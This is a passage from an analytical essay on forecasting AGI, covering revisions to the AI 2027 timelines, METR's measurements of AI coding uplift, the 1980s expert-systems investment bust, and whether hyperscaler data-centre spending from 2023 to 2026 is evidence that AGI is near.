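METR's study changed the best-known forecast of the period, *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027.

In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old one did, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 the group moved the date earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

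The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out in August. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The three judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

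They had also become dissatisfied with time horizons, because they couldn't tell what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1:

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

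Here *u*₀ is the uplift today, *d* is the doubling time in months and *t* is the number of months from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings.
3. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, and 21 months after August 2026 is May 2028.

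All three inputs are uncertain. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, near the top of METR's experimental estimates | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
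| Doubling takes 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Combining the three slower values gives November 2030, while combining the two faster ones gives June 2027. None of these inputs is absurd, so the simple model is compatible with an automated coder arriving next year or in four years. The model is still informative, because even the slow combination gives a date long before Cotra's original median of 2052. But an automated coder isn't AGI, and the model covers only the first part of the path to AGI.

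Besides time horizons and uplift, the group uses revenue to estimate how much more effective compute an automated coder needs. Revenue is appealing as a yardstick because customers pay for help with real work, regardless of benchmark scores. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, and it could keep rising for years even if AI stopped improving. Lifland and colleagues found that all three yardsticks gave similar dates, which they took as mildly encouraging.

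Within three months, the results of METR's study exceeded the August forecasts. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. The group estimated that AI research was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

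In November, Lifland and colleagues therefore turned to a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. It was later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

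That filtering step treats a rough estimate as a precise measurement. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution between about 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and a noisy measurement suggests that it has happened, there is reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The forecasters looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

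Since April 2025, their forecast dates have moved years later and then years earlier. This is partly to their credit, since they publish their reasoning and revise it when the evidence changes, but it also shows how little evidence it takes to move such a forecast. Earlier in 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the group's model with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

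### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR also times people who know no more about the project than a new contractor would. An employee who already knows the project would often be much faster.

Passing an automated test is also a lower standard than doing the job well. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a standard benchmark.

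Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most damaging version of this criticism, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI systems there complete much shorter tasks on real research work than METR's trend suggests. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

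If AI's horizon on real work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks but grows at METR's recent rate, it would lag by about fourteen months, and the forecasts would be only slightly too early. If the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, the gap will keep widening and the forecasts could be wrong by many years. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only about four months at one company, which is too little to establish a trend. It is still a better kind of evidence than another benchmark would be, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

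### What people report about their own speed

Uplift forecasts depend on how much AI helps people, and people judge this badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment the organization ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. The programmers believed that AI had sped them up, but the tasks they did with it took 19% longer.

AI has improved since then. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits. Both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it.

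Self-reports are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if each employee were twelve times as productive, the company wouldn't progress twelve times as fast, because experiments still need computing time. Even so, the gap between twelvefold and METR's estimate of about twofold for the company is a reason not to use staff polls directly.

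Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that, if each line of code is as useful as it used to be, the figure still implies that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

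Lifland and colleagues partly address the problem of flattering reports by noting that if employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion, the exaggeration cancels out of the doubling time. The starting level would still be exaggerated, though, and the proportion may well grow as the tools become more impressive and employees more enthusiastic.

### Learning from little data

AI systems also need far more examples than people do. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many. A system that needs so many examples could do very well at programming, where practice problems are plentiful, and badly in a job where the relevant experience is a dozen past cases and some office history.

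Low data efficiency is a stronger reason to expect uneven progress than to expect progress to stop. A company has to train a model only once and can then run many copies, so an enormous training bill may still be worth paying. The inefficiency matters most for work with slow or ambiguous feedback, where developers can't easily generate more practice problems, and much of the economy consists of such work.

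### A new proof and the useless evaluations

A 2026 result counts strongly against the common objection that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI system that took less than three days to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a previously open problem about quantum computing. The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

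METR's scale cannot measure such a result, because no person had ever completed the task. The proof shows that AI can solve open research problems in at least one field. But Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so this field has clearer feedback than any other.

For its November update, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging quality without an answer key. So does much of AI research, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth the computing time.

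Lifland and colleagues call this skill "research taste". In the typical simulation behind their February 2027 date, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's results make that hard to believe of the public models, though Anthropic's unreleased ones may be better. A 2027 date for superhuman AI researchers therefore depends on AI's judgement improving about as quickly as its programming has, and the few measurements of judgement so far are mostly unfavourable.

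## The AI investment boom of the 1980s

Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the argument from investment because they see investments as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". In the 1980s, governments and companies made similar investments in an earlier approach to AI. Ten years later, most of the money had gone and nobody had built a generally intelligent machine.

### Expert systems

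Most of the excitement was about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by following rules. A rule might be that an order with more circuit boards than the cabinet has slots needs a second cabinet. The program's inference engine finds rules whose conditions hold, applies them, and repeats this with the new facts until it reaches an answer.

The historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how people built these systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the field, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

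The favourite example was XCON, which worked out which parts a customer's order required. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, estimates commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the new AI companies, remembered them appearing about once a week. Other companies sold "Lisp machines", expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used.

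### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments were spending too. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer project, which aimed to replace ordinary data processing with machines that reasoned from stored knowledge. The publicity was more ambitious, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) later described the goal as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. Creative Computing (1984) reported that Japan planned to spend about $450 million and that industry would probably match or even double that amount.

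The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). With that money, researchers built five models of a "parallel inference machine", which divides logical reasoning among many processors. One model had 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum, *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*). The machines worked. The speed of one theorem prover rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and the program later solved some open problems in algebra (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*).

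The project did not produce a machine that could hold a conversation, and computer companies did not want what it had made. Its main software ran only on its own special hardware, while the rest of the industry was moving to general-purpose machines. A ministry committee praised the academic results but judged that companies could not sell them within a few years because they were too far from the market's needs. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren blames the plan, which fixed the phases, milestones and hardware for ten years of basic research in advance, leaving little room to change direction.

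By June 1992 the government was offering the software free to anyone. A New York Times report that month quoted the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as saying that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". Watkins reproduces the report in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) think this criticism is misplaced. In *Japan's technology policy*, they argue that the project's main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that commercial success was never the goal. That is a reasonable defence of the project, but it makes the spending weaker evidence that intelligent machines were near, because a government can fund basic research without expecting them soon.

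### The American response

Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless their government invested massively in expert systems. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes, and American companies formed a research consortium called MCC. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the history of this programme. DARPA wanted machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. It planned to develop chips, computer designs and AI software in parallel and then combine them. To win support, it promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles. DARPA's accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom of information request,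 show that it spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

The initiative's speech recognition and language processing projects met or exceeded their goals, and the navy received two useful planning systems. People also credited a logistics program called DART with helping the American military enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative had spent on AI. But no vision program could reliably turn the millions of data points from a camera into a coherent picture, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Researchers also failed to combine the parts of expert systems into one general-purpose reasoner.

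Roland and Shiman compare this with the Apollo spacecraft, whose managers could plan on a large scale because the components already existed or were within reach. DARPA was trying to set dates for inventions that had not yet been made. Its managers also kept changing the plan and tried at least eight ways of running the programme.

*Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be misleading to call such a varied programme a failure. The programme may well have been worth the money as a way of funding computer research, but it did not produce the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

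In 1984, Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community were all investing in intelligent machines. Their investments were weaker evidence that such machines were feasible than independent decisions would have been, because fear of the Japanese project had helped to start the others. The American budget also reflected salesmanship. Roland and Shiman suspect that the American programme was always more packaging than substance, since getting $1 billion of new money from Congress required promising a great deal.

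### Why hand-written rules stalled

Expert systems were "brittle": they could be good inside their subject and useless just outside it. A program whose rules all concern blood infections can't detect that a patient has some other problem. It has no common sense and can't learn from the mistake, so somebody has to notice the error and write another rule.

Each new rule can also interfere with the old ones. Among 480 rules there are 114,960 pairs that might conflict, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In most pairs the two rules don't interact, but the engineer has to know which ones do. Products and prices change as well, so the rules need continual updating. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

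DEC could afford this. Even at $200,000 a person, the staff would have cost about $12 million a year, far less than the savings DEC reported. Most companies had no task as suitable as DEC's, and many found that software meant to replace scarce experts required hiring other scarce experts. The software also often automated only a small part of the job. Senator gives the example of doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis.

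Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought AI systems needed far more knowledge to overcome their brittleness. In his project, Cyc, he set out to write down the everyday facts that people take for granted. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, after which Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

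Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures may cover the whole consortium, since 400 people could have done Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years. Cyc did not become the self-teaching machine he had planned, partly because its developers could not make so much knowledge consistent. A private company took over the project in 1994, and Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules.

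### How the money left

Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case at a conference in 1984. Within five years the autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, the start-ups would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already calling this possibility the "AI winter". McDermott called it unlikely, but much of it had happened by the early 1990s.

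Lisp machines lost their market to general-purpose workstations, which sold in much larger numbers and improved faster. Companies that sold "shells", inference engines without rules, found that customers wanted finished systems for their own industry. Writing the rules was the expensive part, and a shell did not reduce that cost. These companies declined slowly, and two of the best known, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, lasted until they were acquired in the late 1990s.

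Public funding fell faster. The Fifth Generation project's annual budget dropped from ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991 to ¥1.3 billion two years later, when a smaller follow-on project replaced it, and its workforce at outside companies shrank from 500 to 50. DARPA quietly redirected its programme towards supercomputers for numerical work, and Congress never asked it to explain what had happened to machine intelligence. The supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, one of the programme's main beneficiaries, had sold 90% of its machines to federal agencies and defence contractors before it went bankrupt.

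Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both reached the market at about the same time through start-ups with close ties to universities, and experts had doubted that either was practical. But database companies such as Oracle thrived. Oracle even added rule processing to its product, so part of expert-system technology survived as a database feature.

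### Always twenty years away

People often say that AI researchers have been predicting human-level AI "in twenty years" for as long as the field has existed. The usual evidence is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

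Thirty-four of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that this is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence for this explanation. They rejected the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

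They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted predictions of 10 to 25 years:

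| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years |
|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% |
| Futurists | 47% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% |
| Everyone else | 13% |

The habit therefore seems strongest among people who work on AGI or write about the future, although the groups are very small.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a smaller, cleaned version of the data. It leaves out duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, adds a few missing predictions, and contains 65 in total. Six of the 65 date from before 1980. All six were more optimistic than the typical forecast in the collection, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, but six statements are too few to represent a generation of researchers. The collection also over-represents people who chose to make a public prediction. Similar people answering surveys gave dates about ten years later.

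Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is limited evidence against the rest, because only short-range or very old forecasts could have failed by 2012. By Armstrong's reading, at least half of the cleaned predictions gave a date of 2030 or later, so they haven't failed yet. The data are a good reason to distrust a forecaster who offers only a feeling that AGI is twenty years away, but they don't show that it is always twenty years away, and they have little bearing on forecasts based on measurements.

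### How far the comparison goes

The boom disproves the simplest version of the argument from investment, that heavy spending by well-informed people is enough to show that AGI is coming. The funders had taken expert advice, but the experts were backing the wrong method. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook has only two sentences on learning networks, the basis of today's leading systems, and dismisses them because no such attempt had succeeded. But one bust is not enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

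People who trust today's investment reply first that the sums in the 1980s were tiny. The AI industry now spends about as much in a day as Strategic Computing did in a decade, even after adjusting for inflation. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by someone who worked with the vendors, describes an expert systems business that never became very large and got more attention than it deserved. Companies with so much more at stake have more reason to check their judgement, but they check whether they will earn the money back, which they might do without ever reaching AGI.

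A better reply is that today's companies are paying to expand a method whose returns they have measured, whereas the funders of the 1980s were paying for research programmes. Nobody had anything like a scaling law for expert systems, which got harder to improve as they grew. DEC did measure a return of $40 million a year from XCON, but this misled people because it came from one unusually suitable task. Today's models do many kinds of work, from programming to mathematics, so their success is much better evidence of generality than XCON's was.

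Supporters can also say that the computers were too weak. Even DARPA's target of ten billion instructions a second was only a ten-thousandth of Moravec's later estimate for the brain. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, likewise suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. This is a plausible explanation for the failures in vision but a poor one for those of expert systems, because Cyc has had decades of faster computers and still depends on rules that people wrote. If today's method has a similar weakness that more chips can't fix, one candidate is the poor judgement METR found in AI models in 2026.

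## Data centre spending from 2023 to 2026 as evidence that AGI is coming

AI spending in the 1980s was tiny compared with today's. Most of the money now comes from "hyperscalers", the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta together spent about $141 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure) in 2023, and they expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. If these companies know what they are doing, spending on this scale might be good evidence that AGI is coming.

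### Actual and planned spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the yearly figures below from company reports. The 2026 figures come from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment site.

| Actual spending ($ billion) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
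|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 176 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 132 |
| Microsoft (years ending in June until 2025) | 28 | 44 | 65 | 106 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 83 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 360 | 497 |

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, also counts some leased equipment and gets a nine-month total of over $515 billion. Oracle, a smaller hyperscaler, spent another $21 billion in 2025. Including Oracle, the companies spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint (2026).

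Not all of this money goes to AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, and the rest included spending on warehouses.

Spending plans for 2026 rose during the year. In February, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) put the four companies' plans at about $650 billion. It cited a forecast of $180 billion for 21 other large American companies combined, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors.

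| Forecast spending ($ billion) | 2026, as forecast early in the year | 2026, as forecast in October | 2027, Wachter and Wachter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Total | About 650 | 720–740 | 985 |

No company had issued a formal forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter worked from signed contracts and other disclosures. Other estimates also exceed $1 trillion once they include more companies. The rating agency Moody's expects the four companies, Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion combined (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Moody's*, 2026). S&P Global includes SpaceX instead of CoreWeave and expects more than $1.3 trillion (Gibson, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, 2026).

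These forecasts could be wrong in either direction, but recent ones have been far too low. Analysts originally expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion in its 2027 financial year and now expect $301 billion.

Until recently the companies could easily pay for this spending out of their earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies generated $144 billion more cash from their operations than they spent on capital assets. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026.

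The gap will probably grow. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that an equity analyst expects the four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That spending total looks low, because the October plans for 2026 and Wachter and Wachter's estimates for 2027 already add up to about $1.7 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 alone and to fall about $163 billion short of covering it.

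The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. They have also promised to spend much more than they have so far. According to Moody's, the five largest had $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026, including $1 trillion of data centre leases that had not yet started. Moody's does not count most of these commitments as debt.

### What the spending earns

Cloud computing sales are growing quickly too. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48%.

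Some of this revenue comes from ordinary computing, such as storing company records. Some comes from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computers from the hyperscalers. Jessica Wachter, the finance professor who co-wrote the investment study, told Barron's that growth in those two developers' revenue shows that people will pay for AI. She thinks the risk in data centres already under construction is close to the ordinary risk of owning shares.

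An AI-written summary on the website of the investor Edward Conard describes an estimate that, in a high-investment case, AI infrastructure would have to bring in about $1.3 trillion a year by 2030 to cover its costs and earn a 15% return. That is 7.4 times current revenue and would require growth of about 65% a year for four years. Google's cloud business is growing faster than that, but Amazon's and Microsoft's are not.

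### Spending as an implicit forecast

Sarma and colleagues call the forecast implied by this investment the "market weight signal". Hyperscalers don't publish probabilities of AGI arriving by a given date, but a company that expected AI to stall would presumably not risk so much money on chips.

How much should such a forecast change anyone's mind? Bayes' rule gives a way to work it out. In terms of odds, it is:

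Odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AGI is coming) / (chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 before you look at the spending, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose you also think companies would be 90% likely to spend this much on data centres if AGI is coming by then, and 75% likely if it isn't, because they would still have cloud customers to serve and advertising businesses to protect. The spending then multiplies your odds by 90/75, or 1.2. The odds become 3.6 to 7, which raises the probability of AGI by 2035 from 30% to only 34%.

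The result would be very different if only the prospect of AGI could explain the spending. If the chance of such spending in a world without AGI were 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 79%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how much the companies would spend if they did not expect AGI.

### Reasons to spend without AGI

Technology companies would probably spend a great deal on AI even if their managers thought AGI was a fantasy. Google's advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $328 billion a year at that rate. Some of that money is at risk if people start asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. A fifth of it would be about $66 billion a year, or nearly $400 billion over the six years that Alphabet expects a server to last. This is revenue rather than profit, but protecting it is a strong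 reason to spend heavily on AI.

Amazon also explains its spending to investors in ordinary business terms. The company expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. According to Fitzgerald, nobody mentioned superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's October earnings calls.

That silence is only modest evidence, because executives may avoid raising the subject with shareholders. Hopes for AGI can also influence a hyperscaler's spending through its customers. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon is based partly on agreements to supply 2 gigawatts of computing capacity to OpenAI and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic. Amazon can treat these agreements as ordinary sales even though both customers are trying to build AGI.

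Wachter and Wachter also calculate what companies would have to believe for the investment to break even. They include Oracle and count spending from 2024 to 2027, part of it forecast:

1. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment.
2. From 2024 to 2027, they will spend about $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount.
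3. Suppose they want *M* times as much equipment as before. They have to buy the extra equipment, replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. The total is (*M* − 1) + 0.25 + 0.75*M* times the original stock.
4. Setting this equal to 3.95 gives an *M* of about 2.7.

In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so the spending makes sense if AI businesses have become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom.

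That is a big improvement, but it doesn't require AGI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the total gain to GDP by 2030 is only about 5 percentage points if there are no further breakthroughs. The gain is 58 points in their most dramatic scenario, which requires two more breakthroughs of the same size. They give each breakthrough a 50% chance because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, so the spending figures provide no evidence for those odds.

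The calculation also assumes that the companies are right, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* identifies as its central assumption. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or several companies may each be building for a market that only one can win.

### How good the companies' judgement is

The simple use of Bayes' rule above ignores that spending depends on whether managers *expect* AGI, and they may be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would expect AGI by 2035 if it were coming, and a 50% chance if it weren't. Suppose also that managers who expect AGI have a 95% chance of spending this much. The table again starts from a 30% probability of AGI.

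| Chance that managers who don't expect AGI would spend as much anyway | Ratio | Probability of AGI after seeing the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.09 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.49 | 39% |
| None | 1.60 | 41% |

In the bottom row, the spending proves that managers expect AGI, but the probability that AGI is coming still reaches only 41%, because managers are only 1.6 times as likely to expect AGI if it is coming as if it isn't. The inputs are invented, but whatever the inputs, the spending can't be better evidence than the managers' judgement behind it.

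Managers have some information that outsiders lack. Alphabet and Meta develop their own models and see them months before the public does, and METR's study of Anthropic found signs of acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. But much of the evidence that persuades managers is public, such as benchmark scores and sales. Someone who has already taken that evidence into account should not count it again because a company reacted to it.

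This double counting is part of what Sarma and colleagues mean by circularity. The biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, so the predictions and the investment support each other. An AI developer might forecast AGI within two years, raise money on the strength of the forecast and sign a contract for computers. A cloud company then builds a data centre to fulfil the contract, and observers cite the data centre as independent confirmation of the forecast, even though both rest on the developer's opinion.

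Fear of falling behind also weakens the spending as evidence that AGI is coming. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Day and Bang, says the four companies see a market in which the winner may take everything, and "none of them is willing to lose". A company could spend heavily for that reason without thinking AGI is likely. One worth $3 trillion that sees a 10% chance of losing everything to a rival's AGI could reasonably spend up to $300 billion to remove that risk. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting that "there will be overbuild" because everybody would race.

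Sarma and colleagues are also concerned that a few companies hold enormous amounts of capital and have few comparably attractive ways to invest it. This explained the spending better in 2024 than it does now. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing in the same months of 2026. Companies that give up buybacks and also borrow are doing more than investing spare cash. The latest spending is therefore better evidence of conviction than the earlier spending, though the conviction could still be mistaken or come from fear of a rival.

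The spending also makes AGI more likely by paying for the compute that developers use to train and run their models. This is probably a stronger link between the spending and AGI than what the spending reveals about anyone's beliefs. It still depends on the premise that more computation leads to general intelligence, which the companies' budgets can't establish.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

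Large investment booms have often disappointed investors but left something useful behind. British investors put large sums into railway companies in the 1840s. Railway shares lost more than half their value by 1850, but trains ran on the new lines for generations. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and other companies later used the cheap capacity to carry internet traffic. The financial historian John Turner, interviewed by Barron's, calls such an episode a "useful bubble".

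Relative to the economy, the AI boom is already larger than the telecommunications boom. Wachter and Wachter put telecommunications investment at about 1.5% of American GDP at its peak. The five hyperscalers' spending was about 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and should reach 2.4% in 2026, though some of it takes place outside the United States.

These cases show that a technology's importance is a separate question from whether its investors make money. A crash in AI shares would not show that AGI is impossible or even far away, and large profits would not show that it is near, since companies could earn them by selling useful software to millions of offices.

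The comparison is less helpful for judging whether AGI will arrive. Trains were already running when investors bought railway shares, and glass fibre already carried telephone calls when companies laid too much of it. Those investors misjudged how many customers there would be. People who treat data centres as evidence for AGI are also relying on developers to create something that doesn't yet exist.

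An AI crash would also leave less behind than a railway crash. A railway embankment can last more than a century. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. If spending stopped in 2027, researchers might have a few years of very cheap computation, but by the mid-2030s most of what remained would be buildings and power connections.

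### Why AGI might raise interest rates

Like hyperscalers, investors who lend for thirty years have money at stake, and they have to consider what the world will be like when the borrower repays them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if these investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high.

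Their argument uses a standard formula from economics:

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures how much people prefer having something now rather than later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may want to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer a high rate to attract savings.

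Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. With ordinary growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 1%, or 2%, close to normal for a rich country. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real interest rate would be 31%.

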